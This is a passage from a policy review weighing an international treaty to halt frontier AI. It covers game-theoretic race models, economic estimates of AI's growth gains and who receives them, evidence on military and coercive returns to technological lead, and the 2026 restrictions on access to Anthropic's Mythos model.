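*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND paper, begins with a game between the United States and China in which cooperation brings the highest economic growth but each side does better by sabotaging the other. Growth is a reason to cooperate in this game, but it would be a reason against a treaty to abstain from frontier AI, because both states would give up the growth that AI could bring. Root finds that weapons breakthroughs and the option of a pre-emptive strike make the contest less stable, while risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

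### Why a larger catastrophe may not slow a race

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025), two states decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays the cost of deployment and takes most of the prize, and both suffer if the system turns out to be unsafe. The main result is that once a rival is building, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when the states deploy, because it appears on both sides of a state's comparison between leading and following and so cancels.

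If the follower gets nothing, a state rushes to deploy once the prize exceeds the cost of deployment divided by the chance that the system is safe. With a cost of 10 and a 0.8 chance of safety, this threshold is 12.5. But if each state would lose 200 in a catastrophe, deployment is worth its cost only when the prize exceeds 62.5. If the prize is between 12.5 and 62.5, each state deploys to avoid coming second, although it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the suicide region. If each state would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, the region would extend to 262.5.

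An equal split of the prize would remove the reason to go first. Whether states could split it depends on what it consists of, and Tan uses one number for both the economic value of AGI and the winner's power over the loser. A treaty might divide the economic value. In the opening example, full spillover would raise the payoff of a state left behind by 30, but this would only narrow the gap between it and the builder from 120 to 90. Most of the gap comes from the lead, which counts twice, as a gain of 50 for the builder and a loss of 50 for the other state.

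Tan also considers a state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If the state puts its own chance of building a safe system at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, a catastrophe that would reduce its payoff by 200 adds 20 to the value of going first, and a worse catastrophe adds more. This motive does not depend on wanting a lead. A treaty under which neither side built would remove it completely, but an equal split of the proceeds would not reduce it.

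The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy. Tan accepts this, and says the RAND model differs because Abraham and colleagues study countries choosing before a race has started. If two states can make their choices depend on each other, the catastrophe no longer cancels out, because abstaining together is the only option that removes it.

### A moratorium that ends with a winner

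Roussel and colleagues model something closer to renunciation, since one of the options is a moratorium. A state that races accepts a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses avoids that danger but goes more slowly. They measure the harm from losing control, *C*, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Uncertainty about the technology, σ, determines how much going faster improves a state's odds of winning.

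When the rival pauses, the frontrunner should pause too if

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × *P* − 1

where *W* is the winner's advantage and *P* is the frontrunner's chance of losing when both pause. At parity *P* is 0.5. With σ at 0.1, racing against a pausing rival would raise a state's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent. The threshold is then about 1.59 if the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), and about 0.81 if *W* is 0.7. A state whose rival races on would pause only if *C* were at least 8.9 or 5.9 respectively. Between the lower and upper figures the states are in a stag hunt.

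These thresholds are less encouraging for a treaty than they look. The pause only delays someone's win, so a state at parity still expects a payoff of 1 − *W*/2.

The model of renunciation differs from the model of delay in only one payoff. If both states abstain for good, each gets 0 instead of 1 − *W*/2. The table gives the *C* that each arrangement then requires.

| Arrangement between equal states | *W* = 1 | *W* = 0.7 |
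|---|---|---|
| A delay is stable | 1.59 | 0.81 |
| Permanent abstention beats a joint race | 2.83 | 3.68 |
| Permanent abstention is stable against a hasty cheater | 5.67 | 5.67 |

If winning an AI race brings a smaller advantage over the loser, states can agree on a delay more easily because neither loses much by coming second, but permanent abstention is harder to justify because even the loser would have received a large part of the benefits. Spreading the gains from AI more widely could therefore help states agree to slow development while weakening the case for a treaty to stop it.

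The figures for permanent abstention are probably too high. They score the present situation at 0, the same as losing when the winner takes everything, and most governments would prefer today's balance of power to that. Giving the present situation a higher value would lower all these figures by the same amount without changing their order. The last row has a weakness in the other direction, because it assumes that the cheater hurries and accepts the 15 per cent risk. A cheater with time to build safely would get the full 1, and no value of *C* would deter it.

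Delay and renunciation also appeal to different states. If the frontrunner has an 80 per cent chance of winning and *W* is 1, it would agree to a joint pause even if the harm from losing control were as low as about 0.04, because the pause protects its lead. The laggard would agree only if that harm were at least about 3.1, because racing is its one good chance to overtake. In the opening example the leader held out, since permanent abstention would take its lead away. Which state has to pay the other therefore depends on whether the treaty preserves their positions in the race or ends the race altogether.

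*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies and separates the effect of competition on their speed from the effect of their disregard for others. It follows three labs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, they take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4 per cent.

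The labs go faster than they would if they acted together because each wants to beat the others to a commercial prize and each counts only its own share of the harm its speed may cause. Removing the contest first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap between the probability of catastrophe when the labs race and when they act together. Removing it second closes less of the gap, and the average over both orders is 65 per cent. In a version where racing carries only a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, removing the contest first closes 69 per cent of the gap, and the average is 44 per cent.

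Gan assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research and sets the strength of the contest to produce that choice, rather than measuring how strongly labs respond to it. The model also leaves out the benefits to customers, and under the common rule the labs still reach the finish and collect the prize. The estimate therefore concerns how fast to build, and it suggests that most of the excess speed comes from the positional motive. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, requires safety audits but does not limit speed, so in the model each lab gains as much as before from going faster.

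### Models in which nobody has to build

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* includes an outcome in which neither state builds superintelligence. The states in its model care most about survival, and the paper derives three dangers from the decisive military advantage that superintelligence is supposed to bring. A rival might attack to stop the project, its builders might lose control of it, or the few people in charge of it might gain more power at home than a democracy could contain.

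In the illustrative payoffs, read as the argument requires, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state and a joint race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. A state should therefore hold back if it is more than about 11 per cent sure that its rival will, which supports the paper's claim that verification could be far from perfect. The opening example required 87.5 per cent. Both games are stag hunts, but a state that holds back alone is only slightly worse off than in a joint race under these payoffs, and far worse off in the opening example. The case for loose verification therefore depends on assuming that being left behind is little worse than racing, as well as on the race being dangerous.

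The payoffs also leave out absolute gains such as medicines and growth. Suppose building brought such a gain, whether one state built or both did. If the gain were worth more than 8, each state would do better by cheating, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. If it were worth more than 9, both states would prefer the race to mutual renunciation.

Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a state that would build superintelligence even though it cares only about survival. The state sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the state doesn't. It regards Chinese superintelligence as no better than a loss of control, so it builds. Inspections that cut the chance of China building to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision, even if the technology remained just as dangerous.

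The boundaries between the three games can also be stated as probabilities of catastrophe. Suppose winning is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −9 to each state, and abstaining together is worth 0. Losing is also worth 0, because spillover makes up for the rival's lead. A state that builds alone expects to gain if the chance of catastrophe is below 10 per cent. Two states with even odds of winning expect to gain from a race if that chance is below about 5.3 per cent. They are therefore in a deadlock below 5.3 per cent, a prisoner's dilemma between 5.3 and 10 per cent, and a stag hunt above 10 per cent. If a catastrophe were worth −99, the boundaries would be about 0.5 and 1 per cent.

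Between equals, the deadlock depends on the absolute gain from AI. Two governments could agree on how likely and how bad a disaster would be, and still disagree about a treaty because one expected AI to do more for medicine and economic growth.

The last model values the treaty itself. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees, which are mechanisms in AI chips that prove or restrict how their owners use them, set the value of an agreement that both sides keep at 1. Losing a race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. A state keeps the agreement if

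*U* × (1 − *q*) × *p* < 1

where *U* is the value of winning, *q* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *p* is the chance of winning for the state that cheats first. With a *U* of 1.5 and a *q* of 0.1, the agreement is stable as long as a cheater's chance of winning is below 0.74. If the other side discovers a breach quickly, the chance should stay nearer to 0.5.

The same formula applies to the decision to sign. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from a race, slightly more than the 1 it would get from signing, so on these values it would refuse. It would sign if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17 per cent, or if it received concessions worth slightly more than 0.08. The laggard could make those concessions and still be much better off than in a race, from which it would expect only 0.27.

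Danger may deter less than the formula implies. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a cheater far enough ahead could give up some of its lead to make its system safer, so it partly controls the chance of catastrophe. They also concede that states would probably prefer conquest by other humans to destruction by AI, which makes racing somewhat more attractive than in the model.

Their agreement allows frontier AI development under common rules. A treaty banning development would be worth less than 1 to each side. If the lost medicines and growth reduced its value to 0.8, a cheater's chance of winning would have to stay below 0.59, instead of 0.74, for cheating not to pay. If the value fell below 0.675, a state would gain by cheating even if its rival found out at once and the two then raced on equal terms.

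## Economic estimates of the absolute gains and of who receives them

Published estimates of how much AI will add to economic growth differ by a factor of more than a hundred. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists several of them. The lowest is that AI will add about 0.12 percentage points a year to growth for ten years. The highest is that it will raise growth from about 2 per cent a year to 18 per cent, which would double the size of an economy in a little over four years.

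The low estimates assume that AI makes some existing work cheaper, and the high ones assume that it takes over most work, including research. The difference matters for a treaty because states that gave up frontier development would keep existing AI, which can already make a good deal of work cheaper.

### Adding up savings task by task

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, gives the best-known low estimate. It puts the gain in total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital, at no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. Acemoglu multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the average cost saving on that work. He assumed that AI could help with about 20 per cent of work, measured by wages, and that 23 per cent of this was worth automating, which leaves 4.6 per cent. He put the saving in labour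 costs at 27 per cent. Labour makes up a little over half of all costs, so total costs on those tasks fall by about 14 per cent.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method and got an estimate ten times as large. *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, attributes the difference to the inputs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) used experiments in which consultants, data analysts and managers worked with AI models of different strengths. It assumes that better models will keep cutting the time a task takes by 8 per cent a year.

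| Estimate | Work AI can help with | Part worth automating | Effect on that work | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | Labour costs fall 27% | 0.66% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | Labour costs fall 40% | 6.8% |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 19.9% | No discount | Output per hour rises 175% | About 20% |

The 20 per cent figure is probably too high for the work it covers. If only 23 per cent of the tasks were worth automating, as Acemoglu assumed, the gain would be under 5 per cent. The calculation also uses the 175 per cent rise in output per hour as if it were a cost saving. A worker who produces 175 per cent more per hour spends about 64 per cent less time on each task, and using that figure would reduce the gain from 20 to about 7 per cent.

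Economists disagree about whether to apply Acemoglu's discount. According to *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic left the discount out of an estimate in January 2026 because people who use its model, Claude, have already decided it is worth using. Anthropic estimated 1.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, or 0.7 to 1.2 after allowing for failed tasks and new bottlenecks. Its reasoning is sound for people who already use Claude, but gives little reason to drop the discount for tasks on which nobody has tried it.

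Acemoglu has barely changed his estimate. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, that he expected a productivity gain of about 0.55 per cent over ten years and a rise in GDP of 1 to 1.5 per cent. He also said that huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", which he doubted was near. His estimate is for AI well short of AGI, so a government that expects AGI soon cannot use it as an upper limit on the gains it would give up.

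The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) reports that estimates in the literature range from 0.07 to about 1 percentage point of extra productivity growth a year. Without AI, the bank expects global productivity to grow by about 0.8 per cent a year this decade, so the top of the range would more than double it. Most of the American studies treat the gain as a single boost spread over ten years, after which productivity stays higher but grows no faster than before.

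### Growth when AI does the research

Growth models allow AI to produce new ideas as well, including ideas for better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines how much a one-unit improvement in today's models improves the next generation. If the next generation gains half a unit, the generations from then on gain 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, adding only one more unit in total. If it gains more than one unit, each improvement leads to a larger one, and progress speeds up even with the same number of researchers and the same computing power. A shortage of people, computing power or data can break this feedback loop, although a richer economy can pay for more chips and data.

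Faster progress in AI need not bring equally fast growth in the economy. Suppose making a product takes a hundred equally long tasks. If AI did fifty of them instantly, the same workers could make twice as much. If it did ninety, they could make ten times as much, and if it did ninety-nine, a hundred times as much. Most of the gain comes from the last few tasks, which are also the ones existing AI is least able to do.

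*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two recent models that differ in how much such bottlenecks matter. In a model by Jones and Tonetti, AI can automate both production and research, but the tasks that improve slowly hold back growth. In a model by Davidson and colleagues, growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through the economy fast enough.

The IMF discussed the same question at a workshop in December 2025. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, list energy, slow-moving organisations and work that requires a person to be present among the likely constraints. They also observe that real interest rates show little sign that investors expect extremely rapid growth soon. Such expectations would probably raise rates, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason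 to save.

Most forecasters also expected modest growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in each group expected US growth of 2.5 per cent a year, compared with 2.0 per cent in typical official and private medium-run forecasts. The economists put the chance of exceptionally rapid AI progress at 14 per cent, but even that chance could account for most of the expected gain. If rapid progress added 10 percentage points to growth and anything slower added 0.5, the rapid case would contribute 1.4 points to the expected gain and the slower case 0.43.

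### Productivity so far

US productivity statistics cannot yet show which of these estimates is most accurate. Productivity growth varies from year to year for many reasons, so an AI contribution of 0.07 percentage points would be undetectable, and even a full point could be hard to separate from other causes.

Economists disagree about whether AI has affected the economy yet. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Erik Brynjolfsson saw AI's influence in the American economy's continued growth in 2025, even though it added only 181,000 jobs, far fewer than first reported. Another economist, Torsten Slok, saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the evidence, changed its conclusion in March and now reports signs of AI in the aggregate figures.

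Part of the difficulty is that the two main measures of productivity, output per hour and total factor productivity, were reported in May to be moving in opposite directions (Fortune, 2026). Output per hour rises when firms give each worker more equipment, whether or not they use it well, while total factor productivity excludes that effect. A boom in data centres can therefore raise output per hour before AI makes anyone more efficient.

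The same boom can make the cost of AI look like a benefit, because spending on AI counts toward GDP. The World Bank expects AI to raise growth in the near term mainly through investment. If a country stopped building frontier AI, its GDP would lose that spending, but it could use the workers, electricity and money for something else. The lasting loss would be the productivity gains the investment would have brought.

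### Health and science

GDP is a poor measure of health gains because it counts a medicine at its price and leaves out the years of life it adds. Forecasts such as Amodei's, that AI could cure most major diseases within a decade, include no measured value for the gain. To estimate it properly, economists would need to know which treatments frontier AI would find, how much sooner it would find them than other researchers, and how many patients would receive them.

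Researchers can measure such gains for past inventions. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports that the three-point seat belt has saved roughly 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States. If a government valued each life at $10 million, 300,000 lives would be worth $3 trillion. The United States got this benefit from a foreign invention. A Volvo engineer invented the belt in Sweden in 1959, and the company let other manufacturers use the patent for free.

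The best-known figure for science comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that more than half of the participants gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. The respondents were experts in AI, however, and new ideas still have to go through testing, procurement and production, which AI may not speed up as much.

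### What builders keep

Innovators usually keep very little of the value they create. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that since the late 1940s innovators in the United States had kept about 2 per cent of the total value of their innovations. Competitors copied the innovations, prices fell, and consumers got nearly all the rest.

Nordhaus estimated how gains were split between firms and their customers, not between countries. Many of an American firm's customers are American, so the United States kept far more than 2 per cent. Suppose an AI system is worth 100 to the world, its builder keeps 2, and countries share the other 98 in proportion to their GDP. The United States has about a quarter of world GDP, so it would get 26.5 if an American firm built the system and 24.5 if a foreign firm did.

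Building would therefore add only 2 to what the United States could get as a user. If the builder kept 20 instead of 2, the United States would get 40 by building and 20 by buying. Frontier AI could be closer to this case, since few firms can afford to compete. Barhoumi and colleagues warn that the cost of computing power and data could produce markets where the winner takes most of the profit. But they report that the price of using some frontier models has fallen by more than 99 per cent, which suggests that users have got much of the gain so far.

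### Gains from using AI

Cerutti and colleagues estimate what each region would gain from AI over ten years. They assume that a region's productivity gain depends on how much of its work AI can affect, how well prepared it is to use AI, and whether it has access to the technology. Their model includes no separate gain from building AI.

| Region | Gain in GDP, high case | Gain in GDP, low case |
|---|---|---|
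| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in Asia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

The EU and Switzerland gain more than China, although China is a leading developer of AI. China is nearly as well prepared to use AI, but more of its people work in manufacturing, where AI has fewer uses in the model. Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may underestimate China's gain if AI improves robots and machines.

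They also model export restrictions that halve the productivity gain in low-income countries and in emerging economies other than China. GDP in those regions ends up about 1 percentage point lower on average than with full access, while GDP in advanced economies and China hardly changes. A leading state that withheld AI would therefore gain almost nothing in absolute terms and would only widen its lead over the states it had cut off.

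The model leaves out foreign ownership, so it does not capture profits that flow from countries that use AI to the owners of AI companies abroad. It probably understates the gains of the United States and overstates the gains of countries that buy AI. It also covers generative AI of roughly the kind available in 2025, and many of the gains in the table would remain if development stopped.

### How quickly a technology reaches other countries

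Some inventions spread slowly because their owners keep them secret. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe how the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and hid them for three generations. A Flemish surgeon published a similar design in 1723, and within a decade forceps were part of standard medical practice. AI seems unlikely to stay secret for that long, because developers earn money by selling access and some release their models openly.

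General-purpose technologies can also spread slowly even when nobody keeps them secret. The World Bank reports that electrification may have added about 0.9 percentage points a year to European productivity growth, but only after decades of redesigning factories and putting up power lines. Information technology spread faster and added about 0.5 points. A poor country can sometimes skip a stage. Cerutti and colleagues give the example of M-Pesa, a payment system that brought financial services to Kenyans who had mobile phones but no bank branch nearby.

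AI has reached middle-income countries quickly and the poorest countries hardly at all. According to the World Bank, middle-income countries account for 40 per cent of ChatGPT use and low-income countries for less than 1 per cent. Low-income countries also have less than 0.1 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity. In 2022 only one in four of their people used the internet, and a better frontier model would do little for people who cannot get online.

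Countries with equal access to AI still gain unequally, because AI helps most with office and professional work. Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues studied 16 industries in 56 economies and concluded in *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* that generative AI would probably benefit advanced economies more in the short run. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), published by the OECD, adds that poorer countries have few of the knowledge-intensive services in which most of the gains occur. Those countries might gain more from electricity, schools and wider use of today's AI than from another generation of models.

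### Profits and taxes

The current boom has also enriched countries that supply AI's builders. The IMF expects 32 economies to produce 95 per cent of world growth, down from 54 in its April forecast (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that the strongest performers have close ties to the AI hardware supply chain and little exposure to the energy shock from war in the Middle East. A chip exporter that had never tried to build a frontier model could still lose sales if the United States and China stopped building frontier AI.

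A country that buys AI from abroad may also find the gains hard to tax. *Taxing Cross-Border Services* (2026), an IMF working paper, finds that governments lack the right to tax some of the income of highly digital businesses, and that companies can use payments for cross-border services to shift profits elsewhere. Barhoumi and colleagues also expect automation to reduce revenue from wage taxes.

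Suppose a firm replaces workers who earned 100 and paid 30 in tax with a foreign AI service that costs 40. The firm's profit rises by 60. A 25 per cent profit tax would bring in 15, half of what the government has lost. The country has also sent 40 abroad, so it is worse off until the displaced workers find other work worth more than 40. If a domestic company had supplied the service, the 40 would have stayed in the country. Most productivity estimates leave out this difference because they assume that displaced workers find new jobs.

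### Existing AI, further progress and access

A government considering a treaty to stop frontier AI development should count only the gains that further progress would add, because it would still have existing AI. Much of the gain from existing AI is still to come. The World Bank notes that fewer than one in five American firms use AI, so productivity could keep rising for years after development stopped.

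The figures in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* allow a rough split of the ten-year gain between the models that existed at the time and further progress. They imply that the latest models then raised output per hour by about 81 per cent on the tasks they could help with. If models had stopped improving at that point, the ten-year gain would have been about 9 per cent, and further progress provides the other 11 percentage points. If the calculation uses time saved instead, existing models provide about 5 points and further progress only 2. Later models have already delivered some of that further progress.

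The split is uncertain partly because both versions keep the list of tasks fixed. In growth models, the largest gains come from AI that takes over new tasks or does its own research, and no country has past experience from which to measure those gains. States that agree to mutual renunciation therefore give up the part of AI's value for which economists have the least evidence.

A temporary halt would mostly delay the gain. Suppose further progress would raise growth by 1 percentage point a year for ten years, and a treaty postponed this by a decade. When the treaty ended, the economy would be about 10 per cent smaller than otherwise, and it would catch up over the following ten years. The total loss would be roughly one year's output. At Acemoglu's figure of 0.07 points a year, the loss would be less than four weeks' output. But if AI would otherwise have brought growth of 18 per cent a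 year throughout the decade, by the end the economy would have been more than four times as large as on its historical trend.

These figures leave out the people who would die waiting for a treatment, any catastrophe that the delay might prevent, and the military power that a state could buy with faster growth.

Suppose further progress would be worth 6 to a state if it builds frontier AI and 5 if it buys access instead. The state would lose 1 in absolute gains if it alone stopped building and its supplier kept selling, and all 6 if every builder stopped. A state that was never going to build would lose 5 if the builders agreed by treaty to stop, whether or not it signed.

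## Observed military, coercive and prestige returns to technological leadership

Economists can measure part of what AI adds to output, but there are no comparable statistics for the value of being ahead of rivals. The evidence comes from wars, crises and export controls, and most of it concerns older technologies. It suggests that a lead has been worth a good deal against weak states and much less against states with nuclear weapons.

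### Military edge

Early use of drones recently helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine hold back Russian advances. James Fearon gives both examples in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He expects the armies that first use advanced AI on the battlefield to make similar gains, either against opponents without nuclear weapons or over territory that a nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital. Taiwan is the most worrying case, because Chinese missiles already endanger American forces in the western Pacific and better targeting could help China disable those forces early in an attack.

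Even a much larger lead can be worth little against a nuclear-armed state such as North Korea. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, yet Fearon sees no sign that they have helped it make the Kim regime give up its weapons programme. A nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so the size of that army matters less than it once did. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent.

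The military value of a lead in AI depends on who the rival is. A state without nuclear weapons has more to fear from a neighbour's lead than China has from an American one, so it also has more to gain militarily if both sides give up frontier AI.

A lead in AI research also takes time to become a lead in weapons, because armies need factories, trained crews and many small decisions about how to use a new system. Fearon thinks the largest military benefit may go to the state that best uses AI to make its defence industry more efficient, and that this ability depends on a state's government and society as much as on its AI. He also guesses that AI would favour defenders once several states had it, because attackers must cross open ground where better surveillance would expose them. If he is right, a lead would be worth less for conquest as the technology spread.

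### What nuclear threats have achieved

A stronger state may get what it wants without fighting by making a compellent threat, which is a demand that another state change its behaviour, backed by a threat of force. A deterrent threat aims only to stop the other state from doing something. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) used data on 210 compellent threats and concluded that nuclear weapons are uniquely poor tools for compelling other states. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book, nuclear-armed states succeeded 10 times, or in 20 per cent of their attempts, while other states succeeded in 32 per cent. The nuclear states' success rate was 16 per cent when their target had no nuclear weapons.

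The gap between 20 and 32 per cent is weak evidence that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, but better evidence that they bring no large advantage. Only about 50 of the threats came from nuclear states, and by a simple statistical test, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the weapons made no difference.

*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) reached the opposite conclusion. Kroenig examined 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in 20 crises and found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win. His explanation is that a state with a larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk of one.

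Downes and Glaser (2024) argue in *Compelling with the Bomb* that most of the cases in both datasets involve no nuclear threat. They found ten demands since 1945 that came with an open or tacit threat to use a nuclear weapon. Three plausibly succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. With so few cases, the observed success rate of 30 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 per cent.

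| Study | Cases | Outcome measured | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | 210 compellent threats, about 50 by nuclear states | Whether the target complied | Nuclear states 20%, others 32% |
| Kroenig | 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in 20 crises | Who won the crisis | The side with more weapons won more often |
| Downes and Glaser | 10 threats to use nuclear weapons | Whether the target gave way | 30% succeeded |

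The findings differ partly because the studies address different questions. Sechser and Fuhrmann compare states that have nuclear weapons with states that do not, while Kroenig compares larger arsenals with smaller ones. A state can also win a crisis without compelling anyone, for instance by deterring an attack. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) adds that nuclear crises follow several logics, so results depend on the choice of cases and methods.

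Each side has also found fault with the other's data. In a debate on the blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig (2013) pointed out that in 10 of Sechser and Fuhrmann's 29 statistical models, having nuclear weapons significantly reduced a state's chance of success. He thought this so implausible that the data must be faulty. But weak states may succeed often because they make threats only when the odds favour them, although Kroenig replied that the published tests ruled this out. Higgins reanalysed Kroenig's own result in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that it disappears under other reasonable ways of coding the cases and building the model.

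More fundamentally, success rates do not measure bargaining power. In an example published on Duck of Minerva, strong states demand 90 per cent of whatever is in dispute and weak states demand 30 per cent. If targets accept half of each group's demands, both groups have the same success rate, but the strong states get three times as much. Nuclear states might therefore fail often because they ask for more. Reviewers in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* also noted that ambitious states and states in dangerous places are more likely to build nuclear weapons, so their record may reflect their situation more than their arsenals.

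Downes and Glaser argue that a target that knows about its opponent's weapons and still enters a crisis probably cares enough to resist, so the weapons are a poor guide to who will win. A large nuclear advantage should help more when the threat surprises the target, as it did Japan in 1945. By the same reasoning, a state may win few concessions with an AI lead that everyone has watched for years, but could win many with a capability it had kept secret.

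Nuclear threats may also be a poor guide to AI's value for coercion because they are hard to believe. A government that threatens a nuclear attack over a trade dispute is almost certainly bluffing. A threat to shut down a port's computers for a day is more credible, since the attacker can carry it out on a small scale, deny responsibility and repeat it. Advanced AI could therefore be more useful for coercion than nuclear weapons have been. But a cyber threat specific enough to frighten a target may also reveal which systems the target needs to repair.

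### Withholding a model

Europe's experience in 2026 is a more direct test of what control over frontier AI is worth. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it thought could make large-scale cyberattacks more likely, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. They included 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. POLITICO contacted eight European cyber agencies, and only Germany's confirmed it had opened talks with Anthropic. It had not been able to test the model directly.

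European governments first tried to negotiate. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that the European Commission planned to send officials to San Francisco in late May to ask for access to Mythos. The White House was uneasy about wider sharing. But OpenAI had just given EU authorities its own cyber model, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, so Anthropic was not the only possible supplier. On 2 June Anthropic said it would extend access to 150 more organisations in some 15 countries, including ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (CPO Magazine).

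Ten days later the American government ordered Anthropic to keep its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). To be sure of complying, the company shut both models off for every customer, including Americans. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including the companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the preview version while ENISA lost its access.

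The Commission replied that the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Austria asked the EU to consider hosting Anthropic in Europe (The News International, *Austria lobbies EU to host Anthropic; Seeking AI sovereignty*, 2026). The Commission had already published plans on 3 June to support European chips and triple the EU's data-centre capacity. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, said Europeans had always known about their dependence "but never really felt" it (Fortune, *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI*, 2026). ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026).

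The episode shows that a leading state can cut off its allies overnight, but it is weaker evidence that the state can benefit from doing so. Washington attached no known demand to the order, so Europe had nothing to concede, and American customers lost the models as well. The cut-off also gave Europeans a reason to find other suppliers, so a state that uses this kind of leverage once may have less of it later. Losing European customers could also be expensive for Anthropic, which reportedly has more than 300,000 business customers and whose revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa has grown more than ninefold in a year (Fortune (2026)).

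Mythos also gave its users a smaller advantage than the alarm over it suggested. Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a software flaw that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026). The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. A seven-month lead matters a great deal to an agency defending hospitals at the time, but it also limits how long a supplier can expect to be the only one offering the capability.

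### Withholding chips

Leverage over chips may last longer than leverage over models, because a rival needs more time to copy a chip factory than to train a model. American export controls already restricted which chips Chinese companies could import, but Chinese laboratories could still use Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026 an American rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

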